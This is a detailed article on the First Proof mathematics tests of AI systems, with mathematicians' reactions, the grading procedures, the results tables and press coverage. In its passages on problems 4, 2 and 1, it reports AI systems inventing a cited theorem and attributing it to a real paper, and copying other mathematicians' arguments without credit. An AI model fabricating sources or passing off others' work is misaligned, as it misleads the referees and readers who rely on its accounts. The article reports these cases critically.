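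Comparing the models to graduates is too generous, because graduates also learn to tell when their own arguments fail. Johannes Schmitt, a mathematician in Zurich, told Quanta that models made basic errors no trained person would make, but also came up with subtle and original ideas. Ryu used ChatGPT to prove a simplified version of a 42-year-old conjecture in about twelve hours, but it kept giving incorrect proofs, so Ryu had to pick out the correct steps and feed them back in. "I had to play the role of the verifier," Ryu said. Google's experts also acted as verifiers when they rejected three of the twelve proofs that had passed Aletheia's checks.

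Terence Tao told Quanta that the models were achieving "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures". OpenAI and Google disclosed more of their failures on First Proof than companies do in most demonstrations. OpenAI published its ten attempts, including the wrong ones, and Google published its flawed answers along with the ones it preferred. Neither company released every attempt it discarded, but mathematicians could examine failures as well as successes.

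## Mathematicians who wrote or spoke at length

Andrew Blumberg, Tamara Kolda, Michael Harris of Columbia and Daniel Litt of Toronto responded to the first round at length on 20 and 21 February. Of the four, only Blumberg and Kolda had contributed problems, one each. OpenAI, Google and the organizers had all published their proofs by then, so the four could see much the same results, but they drew very different conclusions about the future.

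### Blumberg on novelty

In Columbia News' *Could AI Supplant a Mathematician?* (2026), Blumberg would not answer the title's question. He said the organizers wanted an honest account of what the models can do, and were not trying to prove that machines will never supplant people "or some other very ...". The Harvard Gazette had announced that humans still rule, which is almost exactly the story he was rejecting.

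Blumberg's own problem, number 5, came out of work with Michael Hill and Tyler Lawson. It concerns G-spectra, objects from topology on which a finite group of symmetries acts. A slice filtration sorts these objects into levels. Blumberg wanted a test for an object's level that uses only its geometric fixed points, which are simpler objects built from what the symmetries leave in place. His version builds on an earlier paper by Hill and Yarnall, but it has to work when only some of the theory's usual operations are available. He chose the problem as a good test of the limits of AI's abilities because it extends a published result naturally but not trivially.

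He said the public models "did OK", with the right formula and small errors in the proof. He would have considered the answers a good start from a graduate student. He also said that "a bunch of them" had invented whole papers, but the comments he wrote for Abouzaid and colleagues a week earlier mention only one and are probably more exact.

This was a fair description of the public models, but stronger systems had already solved problem 5. Google had posted Aletheia's proof two days before the interview appeared, and OpenAI stood by its own proof on the same day.

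Blumberg mainly argued against the view, held by many people, that mathematics must be next because AI has become good at writing code. He said that novelty mostly does not matter in programming, where it helps if somebody has already solved your problem or a similar one. Mathematicians look for what nobody has solved, and the best papers introduce new ideas. He did not conclude that machines could never do this, calling that "an irresponsible position to take".

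The argument is right about the best papers, but it applies less well to lemmas, where a known method in a new setting is often enough. Blumberg also gave an example that weakens it. His colleague Mehtaab Sawhney had recently described how an LLM helped to solve a problem by finding a similar one in another branch of mathematics. Blumberg had just credited programmers with the same habit, and here it produced new mathematics. No mathematician knows the whole subject, but Blumberg said the models "can kind of know all of it". The comparison with programming is therefore more useful than he allowed, at least where progress depends on connecting distant fields.

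### Kolda and the missing citation

Kolda's problem, number 10, comes from fitting a model to a large multi-dimensional table of data with many missing entries. One step requires solving a system of nr equations, where n and r are two of the sizes involved. A standard solver takes about n³r³ operations. An iterative solver starts with a guess and improves it in rounds, each of which multiplies a vector by the system's enormous matrix. In the solution Kolda wrote with Johannes Brust, each round takes about qnr operations, where q is the number of known entries in the table.

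The best AI answer needed less computation, thanks to an insight that Kolda had not seen but called "obvious in hindsight". The insight was probably that the q known entries involve only n different rows of one of the matrices, so the computer can do the slow multiplication once per row instead of once per entry. A round then takes about n²r + qr operations. If n is 1,000, r is 10 and q is a million, that is 20 million operations instead of 10 billion.

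Kolda suspected that the result was already known because ChatGPT and Gemini gave similar answers. She searched for "subsampled kronecker product matvec" and found a paper from January 2016, though she was not sure it was the only source.

Kolda's two accounts of this differ in tone. In the comments released on 13 February, she called the AI's answer "correct and better than the solution I provided" and said she planned to borrow from it, with better attribution. In the essay Harris published eight days later, she cited the same answers as an example of AI "plagiarizing existing literature".

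Kolda co-wrote a 2025 textbook on tensor decompositions, the subject of the problem, and the AI still found a useful ten-year-old method she had missed, which makes it a valuable tool. But anyone who had published the AI's answer unchanged would have unknowingly taken credit for somebody else's idea. Kolda considered this a "killer" flaw in the models, because they cannot reliably identify the sources of their knowledge.

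### Harris and the industry's bluff

Harris introduced Kolda's essay in his newsletter, and was more interested in who had set the test than in the scores. He began, "Mathematicians are finally calling the industry's bluff." He wrote that for years, results on the Olympiad and similar tests had brought AI companies favourable publicity and supported exaggerated predictions. The industry had not sponsored First Proof, and he found the tone of the articles about it "markedly different".

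He blamed editors, not reporters, for what remained of the old tone, because he had found alternative titles for articles in the Times and Scientific American. Both titles favour the industry's view, but editors at the Gazette and the Times also overstated the case in the other direction. In both cases, editors chose headlines with conclusions that the articles did not support.

The word "bluff" is also hard to reconcile with what the organizers said. The day before Harris's introduction appeared, Blumberg told Columbia News that they did not see their relationship with AI as adversarial. The word implies a weak position too, but by then OpenAI had about five correct proofs and Google about six.

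Harris discussed OpenAI's attempts only to object that its staff had guided the model. He added that readers of Karen Hao's book about the company might already be suspicious of anything it claims, especially about mathematics. He did not mention Aletheia, whose proofs had been public for three days. His objection about guidance does not apply to Aletheia in the same way.

His broader point about independence is better supported. The problems and official proofs came from outside the industry, so mathematicians could check the companies' claims against them. OpenAI cited the organizers' commentary as one reason for withdrawing its proof of problem 2.

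### Litt's lost bet

Litt's essay, "Mathematics in the Library of Babel", came out on 20 February. The economics blog Marginal Revolution reproduced parts of it in a post, *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026). According to the post, people generally see Litt as a sceptic who pushes back at hype. This reputation made his main announcement more striking.

In March 2025 Litt had bet Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, that by 2030 AI would not be able to autonomously write papers as good as the best few of 2025 at a cost comparable to that of human experts. He gave Besiroglu odds of three to one, which makes sense only if he put AI's chance of success at 25 per cent or less. "I now expect to lose this bet," he wrote, which means he now put that chance above 50 per cent.

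Besiroglu (2025), in *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k*, set the terms of the bet. The AI must produce number theory papers at the level of the Annals of Mathematics, using at most $100,000 worth of computation per paper and no detailed mathematical guidance from anyone. Litt will decide whether it has succeeded, so his prediction was about his own decision. His summary of the bet sets a somewhat higher bar than Besiroglu's terms, since "the best few papers" of a year are better than a typical paper in the Annals.

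Litt had moved his timelines gradually over the past year, and he thought little in the essay differed factually from what he had written before. He wrote it because he realized he had misjudged the models that already existed. He thought the mistake had shown more in the mood of his comments than in their content.

*A New Consciousness of Mathematics*, an essay by Panidapu, a student, on the future of the subject, quotes Litt as finding the correct solutions amid "an enormous amount of garbage" and calling a few of them "arguably semi-autonomous". Litt thus accepted much of what the critics said about bad proofs and human help, but still expected to lose his bet. His forecast depends on the best systems, and a test can show that those have improved even if most of the proofs it produces are bad.

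Litt also had a small connection to one of the entrants. In their paper on Aletheia, which came out four days after his essay, Feng and colleagues thanked him for unspecified help. They also thanked Daniel Miao and Gilad Lerman, who wrote the forerunner of problem 9 with Kileel, so some of the people thanked were probably evaluating proofs. Such thanks are routine in mathematics and do not imply employment, but they do mean that Litt was not a complete outsider.

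His revised forecast now looks safe, and perhaps too cautious. By May, Gowers considered OpenAI's unit distance paper worthy of the Annals. Litt is also unlikely to win because of the bet's cost limit. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Month AI Conquered Math* quotes a later announcement of ten results on long-standing open problems, for which the computation would have cost about $2,000, or 2 per cent of what the bet allows for a single paper. Litt could still argue that the unit distance conjecture belongs to geometry, and that nine mathematicians rewrote the proof, but the bet has more than three years left, and later papers may not be open to such objections.

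### The library of all proofs

The title of Litt's essay refers to a 1941 story by Jorge Luis Borges about a library that contains every possible book of a certain length, nearly all of them gibberish. Litt's thought experiment is a library of all proofs.

A computer could in principle build such a library by generating every string of symbols in turn and keeping those that a proof-checking program accepts. It would eventually reach a proof of every provable statement, but there are far too many strings for this to be practical. With an alphabet of 50 symbols, there are about 10¹⁶⁹⁹ texts of just 1,000 characters, and much of a mathematician's skill goes into finding the few that matter.

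If the library were real and had a good catalogue, that skill would lose much of its value. Mathematicians would still have to decide which theorems to look up and understand what they found. Litt put a lot of weight on this work. In his essay, he described human research as relying on "discovering analogies and philosophies", tasks at which the models' performance was still unclear. In Science Friday's *Move over, vibe-coding. Vibe-proving is here for math* (2026), a radio discussion from late March, he said the most influential mathematics is often a way of thinking that spreads through a community, not a particular theorem.

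The programme also played a clip of the mathematician Steven Strogatz, who expected computers to become oracles whose correct results nobody could understand. Litt agreed that this would be a little unsatisfying, since his goal is to understand mathematics. But he asked why an AI that could prove an awesome theorem should not also be able to explain it really well.

Litt also thought AI is probably "bigger than the computer". Computers have changed mathematics in limited ways. Mathematicians use them to generate examples and occasionally to finish proofs with hundreds or thousands of cases, such as that of the four-colour theorem. In The World's *AI is rapidly changing math, and mathematicians are defining their role* (2026), Litt called AI "a natural continuation" of this work. The two remarks are compatible if AI extends automation from calculations to arguments. He meant "bigger than the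 computer" as a forecast, since he told Science Friday in March that AI had not yet done anything revolutionary in mathematics.

### Did the models reason or retrieve?

Kolda gave the firmest answer. She described an AI system as a set of equations with weights learned from data, and wrote that she had no illusions about its "genuine reasoning capability". In her experience, a model is more likely to solve a problem when the general approach is common in the literature. Blumberg similarly said that the two problems the public models had solved were close to published work, which was "what you would expect".

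That explains the public models' score well, though even they did more than retrieve existing proofs. On problem 9, the best answer used the same equations as Kileel's, which generalize those in the 2024 paper. But it used the symmetries of a geometric space to prove that they work, whereas Kileel had picked out particular equations and calculated directly. Kileel found part of the model's argument "somewhat fidgety" but essentially correct.

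Kolda also conceded that models often succeed even when the solution is in different terminology or has to be "cobbled together from multiple sources". Mathematicians often prove lemmas the same way. If retrieval includes translating several results into common terminology and combining them, it overlaps with what mathematicians ordinarily call reasoning.

Litt told The World that, as a rule of thumb, the tools can do what a world expert in the relevant area would find easy, without saying how they do it. This fits the lemmas the public models succeeded on, and it explains why a model can be so useful to someone who isn't such an expert. It fits Aletheia's proof for problem 7 less well, because Weinberger had listed that question as open. Kolda's account doesn't predict that success either, unless the "general approach" is so general that almost any proof would qualify.

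Problem 10 shows how hard it is to tell from the answers alone whether a step is original. Aletheia A went beyond the trick that reduced the computation in each round. It found a calculation to do once at the start, after which the amount of computation per round no longer depends on the number of known entries. Feng and colleagues wrote that the agent derived this step autonomously. They may be right, but Kolda's experience shows that a step without a citation can still have a source.

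Her point about equations is a reasonable objection to talk of AI consciousness, but it does not help to decide such cases because it applies equally to the model that disproved the unit distance conjecture in May. Such a process can still produce arguments that specialists had not found.

### Will mathematicians be replaced?

Kolda was the only one of the four to answer with a plain no. Mathematicians will use AI as they have used computers and the Internet, she wrote, "but they will not be replaced by them". She argued that this would hold even if developers fixed the invented citations and false claims. The mathematician's role would then be to judge which questions to ask, which theorems to prove and which algorithms to write.

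She drew on her career in applied mathematics. Her main job is to turn clients' vague problems into precise mathematical questions, and she has often relied on brilliant collaborators to find the answers. She thought an AI might have found those answers, but it would have had no opinion on whether the questions made sense. Her collaborators argued with her about that, and sometimes changed her "entire mathematical viewpoint".

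This is a good description of what a solver without opinions would lack, but it is a stronger argument for keeping Kolda's role than her collaborators'. If AI can find the answers, a project may need fewer people, even if somebody still has to ask the question. Kolda also wrote that judgment requires experience, which is why advisers choose problems for beginners. Beginners gain that experience by solving the problems, and Kolda placed the First Proof problems at or above the level of a graduate student with specialized knowledge. If AI takes over solving such problems, it is unclear how the next generation will develop judgment.

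Blumberg expected AI to "really disrupt" the training of junior people, but he thought some of the disruption could be good because big lectures were never the best way to teach. He did not try to predict the other effects, because he thought people are "astonishingly bad" at guessing what happens when something expensive becomes cheap. As an example, he said that nobody on Star Trek guessed about Instagram.

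Litt doubted that any part of mathematical research is permanently closed to AI. He asked whether an LLM could invent something like a scheme or a perfectoid space, two concepts that reshaped algebraic geometry, and added, "Could I? Could you?" Most mathematicians never invent anything of the kind, so AI could compete with them without doing so either. Litt told The World that he expected AI to produce high-quality research autonomously within five years, though he thought that people working with AI would do better. He acknowledged that his colleagues did not all agree.

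Kolda and Litt therefore disagree about whether AI will develop good taste in questions, which later evidence can settle. The results since February are mostly about problems that people had already posed, which fits Kolda's position. Her comparison with the Internet has held up less well, because no earlier tool settled famous conjectures.

Harris treats the replacement of mathematicians as a decision rather than a prediction. In *Mathematics is not rational really*, published in Silicon Reckoner later in the year, he calls the tech industry's vision of mathematics without mathematicians "a political intervention". He also discusses the Leiden Declaration, which urges mathematicians to affirm that credit and responsibility belong to humans, and Gowers's objection to that passage. Gowers has written about a future without human mathematicians since 1999. He thinks it is very likely, though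 the prospect does not make him particularly happy.

Harris is right that no benchmark can determine whether a university keeps its mathematics department. But the people who make that decision also read the headlines, so it is hard to separate what AI can do from the politics.

### Who will check the proofs?

Kolda handles cases of author integrity as vice president for publications at the Society for Industrial and Applied Mathematics, where she sees the harm unchecked AI text does. She calls the worst of it "Human-AI scrapple", after a dish made from pork scraps. The term refers to AI output that people have assembled into a paper without careful validation. Fabricated citations make some cases obvious, but editors and referees need more effort to detect weak arguments, missing citations or incoherent reasoning.

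A missing citation can be harder to catch than an invented one, because a referee can look up an invented reference and find that it does not exist. The answers to her own problem, problem 10, contained correct mathematics and no false statements, but they did not cite the 2016 paper. A referee would have had to know the paper already to notice the omission. LLMs invented a paper in answer to Blumberg's problem, but he can still use them to compile his bibliographies, perhaps because an author who knows the literature can spot a false entry at a glance.

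Litt told The World that the models are "not truth-seeking" and often produce purported proofs that are very difficult to check. He told Science Friday that in September 2025, about twelve papers on mathematicians' main preprint server mentioned the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem with a million-dollar prize, in the title or abstract. As far as he could tell, eleven were nonsense generated by AI.

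Google's entry shows how difficult checking is even for willing experts. Its team misjudged answers to problems 7 and 8 before the deadline. It also marked Aletheia A's answer to problem 10 as incorrect because of a miscommunication between an expert and the lead author, though experts later preferred that answer to Aletheia B's. This mistake and the one on problem 7 would have meant rejecting good mathematics, whereas critics of AI proofs usually worry about missed errors.

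The problem was much larger outside the companies. In a post on the social network Mathstodon, Tao described a "chaotic response" to the first round, with many more plausible solutions than experts or automated tools could readily verify or digest. He took this as an early sign that proofs are going from scarce to abundant. He uses "digestion" to mean turning a correct proof into something people understand, which Litt's library would not do.

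Litt expected people to go on checking AI proofs for some time. He saw promise in autoformalization, in which AI translates a proof into computer-checkable code, but in March he did not expect it to be practical in every area of mathematics within a couple of years. Ordinary AI reviewers could not replace human checkers either. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* reports that its checker worked well on Aletheia's valid proof for problem 7, but that the flawed proof had to be simplified before testing whether the checker could find the real error.

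Formal proof has since advanced quickly. "The Riemann hypothesis" shows that computers can now check an AI-assisted proof that is far too long for any referee. Litt's forecast covered every area, so one success does not refute it, but a proof of that size makes his caution look less necessary than it did in March.

Wider use of formal proof would have settled some of the arguments about the first round. The experts on problem 8 disagreed about whether a few vague steps needed more detail, and a proof assistant would have rejected those steps as written. Formal proof would not have answered Harris's question about how much OpenAI's staff had helped. It also would not have helped Kolda, because a computer can confirm that a method works without showing that somebody else published it in 2016.

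## What the second round was meant to test, and what it showed

On 14 March, a month after the first round had ended without an official score, the organizers announced a second. This time they ran every AI system themselves, and thirty mathematicians refereed the answers. That settled most of the argument about how many problems AI had solved. Journalists still disagreed about what the number meant. Headlines within a week of the results included both a claim that humans had outperformed AI and a question about whether human mathematics was over.

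### What the first round had lacked

Abouzaid and colleagues had declined to call the February problems a benchmark, because there were only ten and nobody had specified how to grade the answers. They asked the public to help work out how to prompt the models, what form an answer should take and whether they had missed any contamination. In March, Williams described the round to Scientific American as an experiment to gather feedback for a more formal test.

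The organizers knew least about how much human help the systems had received. OpenAI had disclosed some of its staff's suggestions to the model and Google had reported none, but nobody outside the companies could check either account. The organizers therefore wanted to prompt the systems themselves. In March they were still willing to test unreleased models, but only if they could run them, "because otherwise," Abouzaid said, "it's not clear what we're testing".

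The organizers also planned to pay anonymous reviewers to serve as official referees. In February, volunteers on a message board and experts chosen by the companies had checked the solutions, some of which proved nearly impossible to vet. Williams later told Howlett that grading an AI-generated solution is "kind of a painful, thankless task", which is a good reason not to rely on volunteers.

Choosing the problems also needed a stricter procedure. The first ten came from the organizers' own work, and Hairer's sketch of one proof was already online. The organizers had also tried the questions on ordinary chatbots, and by their reading of the terms of service, Google could keep a chat for up to three years if a human had reviewed it.

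Abouzaid gave Scientific American a broader reason for this effort. He wanted to tell young people what the field would look like in a few years, and that required finding out what the systems could do. The student who wrote to Hairer had asked for that kind of forecast.

### Choosing the problems

Four of the eleven organizers (Abouzaid, Srivastava, Ward and Williams) served as editors and invited other mathematicians to contribute. Each problem had to require a nonstandard insight and have an unpublished proof of at most eight pages, up from about five in February. The contributors agreed not to discuss their problems with any AI outside a controlled setting, and not to work for AI companies between March and September. They also wrote down in advance what was new in their proofs and how hard the problems had been. An expert refereed each human proof.

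In late April the contributors tried their problems on versions of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, through a service that kept no record of the questions. Each model had half an hour. The editors then discarded two problems, according to the June report by Abouzaid and colleagues. A model had immediately reduced one to a known result, and a model's search had found a paper from which the other quickly followed. No model solved any of the ten problems the editors kept.

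In *First Proof, Second Proof*, the mathematician Anna Gilbert described the workshop where about twenty candidate problems went through this process. One contributor discovered that the models could solve his problem once it was suitably phrased. Gilbert's own problem combined probability with graph theory, and the models had struggled with one step. By June, OpenAI had announced so many results in combinatorics that she expected models to handle this step easily too. The editors put the problem in a separate, ungraded set for the public, which they planned to start releasing on 17 June.

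The April trials make the scores of the two rounds hard to compare. In February, the organizers did not exclude problems that a model could solve. For the second round, several leading models had already failed on every one of the ten problems in the trials. Scoring half marks on such a set is more impressive than scoring half marks on a random sample of lemmas, and it does not mean that AI fails on half of what mathematicians ask it.

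### Running and grading the test

First Proof's *Second Batch Announcement* (2026) promised each system one attempt per question and no further interaction. An entry could be either a public model with a prompt or a harness (code that calls public models repeatedly to write and check a proof). Between 28 May and 1 June, the organizers ran each system on a fresh rented server for up to 24 hours, giving it a file with all ten problems. They later published the code, logs and costs. Abouzaid and colleagues describe the systems' autonomy as "near-guaranteed".

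The editors replaced the systems' names with those of animals, such as Ocelot and Badger, and gave each answer to two or three referees. The referees met at Harvard on 4 and 5 June and chose among four ratings:

- Essentially flawless: any remaining disagreements are about style.
- Minor revisions: the answer has a few errors that are easy to correct.
- Major revisions: the strategy may work, but repairing it would take significant effort.
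- Reject: the strategy is not clearly salvageable.

The first two counted as passes. Referees called a revision minor rather than major if they were confident that a competent colleague would get it right without their checking it. Google's experts had no such test in February, when they split over whether the gaps in Aletheia's proof for problem 8 were minor.

The editors also told referees not to rate a correct and comprehensible proof below "minor revisions", however bad its writing or citations. A pass therefore means that the mathematics is right or easily repaired. Despite the rating's name, a journal might not accept the paper.

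### Public models only

The organizers said in March that they might run internal models, but later decided against it. They turned down offers to test some, according to the Harvard staff writer Eric Moskowitz. Williams said that a public service for mathematicians had to test models that mathematicians could use.

The decision meant that anyone with enough money could rerun the test, and that mathematicians could see from the results what a given proof would cost. It also prevented companies from entering systems that nobody else would ever see. However, the organizers could inspect only the harnesses, not the models inside them. Howlett described ChatGPT 5.5 Pro as several models combined in an opaque framework.

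Because of the eligibility rule, the test could not show how good AI had become. OpenAI had announced its disproof of the unit distance conjecture eight days before testing began, but the model responsible was not eligible. In *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*, written for Nature, Castelvecchi (2026) named two other excluded systems, Google's Aletheia and the full version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. Kevin Barreto, the Cambridge mathematician who had found the public models disappointing in February, told Castelvecchi that he would have liked to see the companies' internal models tested, "just to see where the actual frontier currently is".

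The rule matters little to a mathematician deciding whether to buy a subscription. It is a bigger problem for a student deciding on a career, because a test of public models always runs some months behind the companies' internal ones. The same thing happened on 6 October, the day after the organizers finished testing for their third round, when OpenAI published *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, a broad set of new results from another internal model.

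### Money from AI companies

The first round had no funding. For the second, the organizers set up a non-profit foundation and asked for donations from the companies whose systems they were considering. Anthropic and OpenAI donated, and a grant from Google.org was pending in June. The Survival and Flourishing Fund and the AI for Math Fund also provided support.

Taking AI companies' money looks awkward for a project that began partly because such companies were grading themselves. Gilbert compared the danger to drug companies paying for research or even designing the trials, and wrote that the contributors were working hard to avoid conflicts of interest. The organizers accepted only unrestricted donations. They spent the companies' money on creating problems and assessing solutions, including modest research funding for the referees, and paid none of it to the editors or the foundation's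 directors. They sought separate money from foundations to test the academic systems.

OpenAI was therefore helping to fund the people who graded its model. The animal names made it hard for referees to favour ChatGPT over its rivals, but could not stop them from being generous to AI in general. That would have helped OpenAI just as much, since three of the four systems ran mainly on its model. The published referee reports are a better safeguard, because any specialist can compare them with the proofs. The reports do not read as lenient. Referees rejected almost half of the answers and were often scathing about those they passed.

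### The June results

The organizers published the results on 10 June. Of the 39 answers, the editors rated 5 essentially flawless, asked for minor revisions to 12 and major revisions to 3, and rejected 19. The scores below count the answers that the editors passed.

| System | Main model | Passed | Problems passed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 6 | 1, 2, 3, 5, 7, 9 | $3,186 |
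| UCLA Moonshot Harness | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | 1, 2, 6, 7, 9 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | – | 5 | 1, 2, 6, 7, 9 | $117 |
| Momus (Princeton) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 7 | $1,014, estimated |

At least one system passed each of seven problems. The best answers to problems 8 and 10 needed major revisions, and the editors rejected all four answers to problem 4.

Technical faults affected the ranking. ProofCouncil returned nothing for problem 6 because OpenAI's servers kept returning errors for longer than its code allowed. Abouzaid and colleagues thought it plausible that ProofCouncil would otherwise have earned a top rating there, since it did at least as well as ChatGPT on every other problem. ChatGPT's answer to problem 6 came from a separate retry, which the June report mentions only in a footnote about running times. If the organizers had treated the two systems alike, the score would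 have been either seven to five or six to four. Faults also corrupted at least four of Momus's calls to the model, so its single pass is weak evidence of what Princeton's design could do.

Spending more on computation did not always help. UCLA's harness cost 41 times as much as ChatGPT alone and passed the same five problems. ProofCouncil, which could consult models from Anthropic and Google as well as OpenAI's, passed two that ChatGPT failed. *ProofCouncil* (2026), its developers' account, leaves out problem 6 and reports six solutions to ChatGPT's four, at about $350 per problem compared with $12. The system spent $951 on problem 4 and failed it. Abouzaid told Howlett that he worried about a future in which grant proposals include large sums for buying AI computation.

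ProofCouncil's pass on problem 3 is the most debatable. Sudakov and Milojević asked for which probabilities p an inequality about weighted coin tosses always holds. Their own answer was incomplete. They proved the inequality for every p up to 10⁻⁴⁶ by connecting it to a conjecture from the 1980s, and suspected that it might hold up to 1/3. ProofCouncil missed the connection that Sudakov and Milojević considered the main novelty. It proved the inequality for p = 1/k, where k is any positive whole number, and for a further family of fractions that seems to be new. It also found counterexamples for every p above 1/3 except 1/2 and 1. All three referees judged this correct and recommended minor revisions. That is a reasonable verdict on a piece of research, but it is generous to call the problem "solved", and without it the combined total would be six.

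### A new proof on problem 5

Problem 5 concerns a string, fixed at both ends, that jitters at random and gets a push wherever it touches height zero. Butkovsky, Mattingly and Zambotti asked whether it can have more than one statistical equilibrium, meaning a distribution of shapes that stays the same over time. They proved that it can't, which took four to five weeks and required people with different expertise.

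The problem is hard because the push acts only at a single height and is infinitely sharp there. Mattingly explained in the statement he wrote before the test that this makes several classical methods fail. One of them uses Girsanov's theorem, which compares a random process with a push to the same process without it. The human proof took a less direct route.

ProofCouncil got a classical approach to work. It used the stochastic sewing lemma, which the human proof used differently, to prove an estimate that controls the push. This let it treat the push as a small disturbance and apply Girsanov's theorem to compare the string with one that receives no push. The resulting intermediate result was stronger than the one in the human proof, and uniqueness followed by standard arguments. All three referees rated the answer essentially flawless, though they wanted clearer writing.

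ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, the model that did most of ProofCouncil's work, failed on the same problem when the organizers queried it alone. It cited a theorem as if it held for every starting shape, but the theorem allows exceptions, and ruling them out was the whole difficulty. The referees said a non-expert would have trouble finding the error. The contrast suggests that the extra checking in a harness can turn a plausible but flawed argument into a proof, though each had only one run, so the difference could also be luck.

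### An invented theorem on problem 4

Larry Guth's problem 4 is about mapping one four-dimensional box, R, onto another, S, without enlarging the area of any surface inside R. If the shortest side of R is much shorter than that of S, R has to be large in some other way. Numbering each box's sides from shortest to longest, Guth asked for a proof that, for some positive constant k, either R₃R₄ > kS₃S₄ or R₁R₂R₃R₄ > kS₁S₂^(1/2)S₃^(3/2)S₄.

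ChatGPT cited a "Quoted Theorem" that was essentially the statement it had to prove, and attributed it to an earlier paper by Guth that contains no such result. UCLA's harness proved a weaker theorem that follows from standard facts. Momus began with two false inequalities, which a referee refuted by enlarging both boxes by the same factor and noting that the two sides of each inequality grow at different rates.

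ProofCouncil's answer was better than the rejection suggests. It stated that it had not proved the result, and the referees found that its first half went beyond the existing literature. It then reduced the problem to a complicated inequality but gave no reason to believe that the inequality holds. An honest partial answer is far more useful to a mathematician working on the problem than ChatGPT's invented citation, but both answers received the same rating.

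How long people took to solve the problems does not explain the failure on problem 4. Guth had needed about two weeks, spending a third of his working time on it. Problem 6, about lattices built from trees, had taken its two authors four to five months of serious effort, yet two systems solved it almost perfectly. Williams told Castelvecchi that the unsolved problems were not necessarily harder than the others, but tended to be further from anything in the literature.

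### Uncredited borrowing on problem 2

A Möbius band is a strip with a half twist and its ends joined. In 2025 Richard Schwartz published a proof that a paper band must be more than √3 times as long as it is wide, which settled a conjecture open for almost fifty years. For problem 2, Schwartz replaced the paper with flat triangles that change size in a prescribed way, and asked for a proof that √3 is still the limit. An AI would have to either find its own argument or recognize that the 2025 paper was relevant and translate that proof to the new setting.

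Three systems adapted Schwartz's argument, which looks for two straight lines across the strip that end up perpendicular in the same plane, forming a T, and works out how long the strip must be to allow this. Some of the answers copied his terms "T-patterns" and "bends", and even the labels B, T, D and H. ProofCouncil did not cite Schwartz's paper. UCLA's harness cited two older works but not Schwartz's. One referee, whose identity the editors admitted was easy to guess, called this omission "pretty shocking". ChatGPT cited the paper only as background to the other half of the proof.

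Abouzaid and colleagues wrote that a human who submitted such work would be accused of plagiarism. All three answers still passed because the mathematics was correct. The translation does show ability, but Schwartz had expected that a good graduate student who knew the paper could do it fairly quickly. He had also written that he would be "wildly impressed" by a correct solution unlike his own, but no system provided one for the main argument. The second half of ProofCouncil's answer was more original, and its construction from six triangles surprised the referees.

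The borrowing extended beyond one problem. On problem 1, referees complained that UCLA's harness and ChatGPT had not cited closely related work by Dan Turetsky, which they thought the systems had probably used. In February, Kolda had found a missing source only because she looked for it. The second-round referees knew the literature and found missing citations in most of the passing answers.

### How the press described the same grades

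Howlett's article for Scientific American, published on the day of the results, was headlined "AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet" and described AI models as useful but deeply flawed assistants. On a common American scale, 70 per cent earns a C–, so the grade fits the four systems' combined total better than any single system's score. A letter grade also suggests an ordinary exam, although the editors had selected the problems partly because several AI models could not solve them.

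Nature's headline two days later, "Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test", has the same flaw as the Harvard Gazette's "humans still rule", because no human took the test. Castelvecchi's article is more careful and gives the best system's score as six. But it ranks UCLA's harness above ChatGPT, although both passed the same problems. On 17 June, Husain (2026) reported the story for Gulf News as a contest with a winner, in *AI just took the world's hardest maths test and humans won*.

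The Washington Post's coverage, by contrast, was alarmed. Johnson reported the combined score of seven under a headline about whether AI meant the end of mathematics as a human endeavour. The article also covered the unit distance result, which explains the alarm better than the First Proof scores do. Hairer told Johnson, "Of course, everybody's impressed, that's the easy question." In February he had mainly doubted that such models would have new insights. Now he complained that making sure an AI proof is right takes a lot of effort, and that the model does not write "in an honest way".

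Harvard's headline, "Humans still doing the heavy lifting", is easier to defend than Nature's. People wrote and solved the problems, and thirty spent two days refereeing the answers. Abouzaid told the university's reporter that a main finding was "how hard it is to check these solutions". But readers could also take the headline to mean that people helped with the proofs, which the organizers had taken great care to prevent. ChatGPT produced five passing proofs for $117 without human guidance.

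Formal grading narrowed the disagreement about the score. In February a reader could find counts of two, five, six and eight. In June the press gave six or seven, and anyone could look up which answers had passed and why. Howlett gave ProofCouncil "six or seven" and ChatGPT "four to five", and attributed the uncertainty to borderline ratings. The trouble with problem 6 would produce the same ranges. When referees disagreed, they were usually divided between neighbouring ratings. On problem 8, for instance, they debated whether ProofCouncil's answer deserved rejection or major revisions, either of which meant that it failed.

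The grades could not show whether six out of ten was a good score. Referees had judged each proof by the standards of a mathematics journal, which was the right way to check if it was correct. But headline writers were comparing AI with top mathematicians, with an average student or with its own performance a few months earlier, and the test had not made any of these comparisons.

### The third batch

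The organizers ran a third round in October and changed the grading to address two issues that arose in June. Referees scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately, so a correct proof could lose marks for hidden sources. Wrong answers could receive negative scores, while a blank or an admitted partial result scored zero for correctness. That rule would have helped ProofCouncil's honest attempt at problem 4.

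The limit on human proofs rose to twelve pages. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) lists five systems, including the first entry from Anthropic, a harness called Siege that runs on Claude Opus 5.5. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, gives the number of problems each system passed:

| System | Main model | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra and others | 9 |
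| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | – | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege (Anthropic) | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 |

Siege scored low partly because it left some problems unanswered. It declined to answer five, according to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026), so it passed three of the five it attempted.

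In its press release of 14 October, First Proof (2026) reported that each of the ten problems had been solved by at least one system, and that ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model had each answered two more problems correctly than in June. The published decisions match this for OpenAI but show an increase of three for ProofCouncil, unless one credits it with the problem 6 answer it never delivered. *From Solvers to Research* warns against pooling the two rounds, because both the problems and the scoring changed. Still, the longer proofs give no reason to think the October problems were easier, and the costs fell to $1,888 for ProofCouncil and $36 for OpenAI's model.

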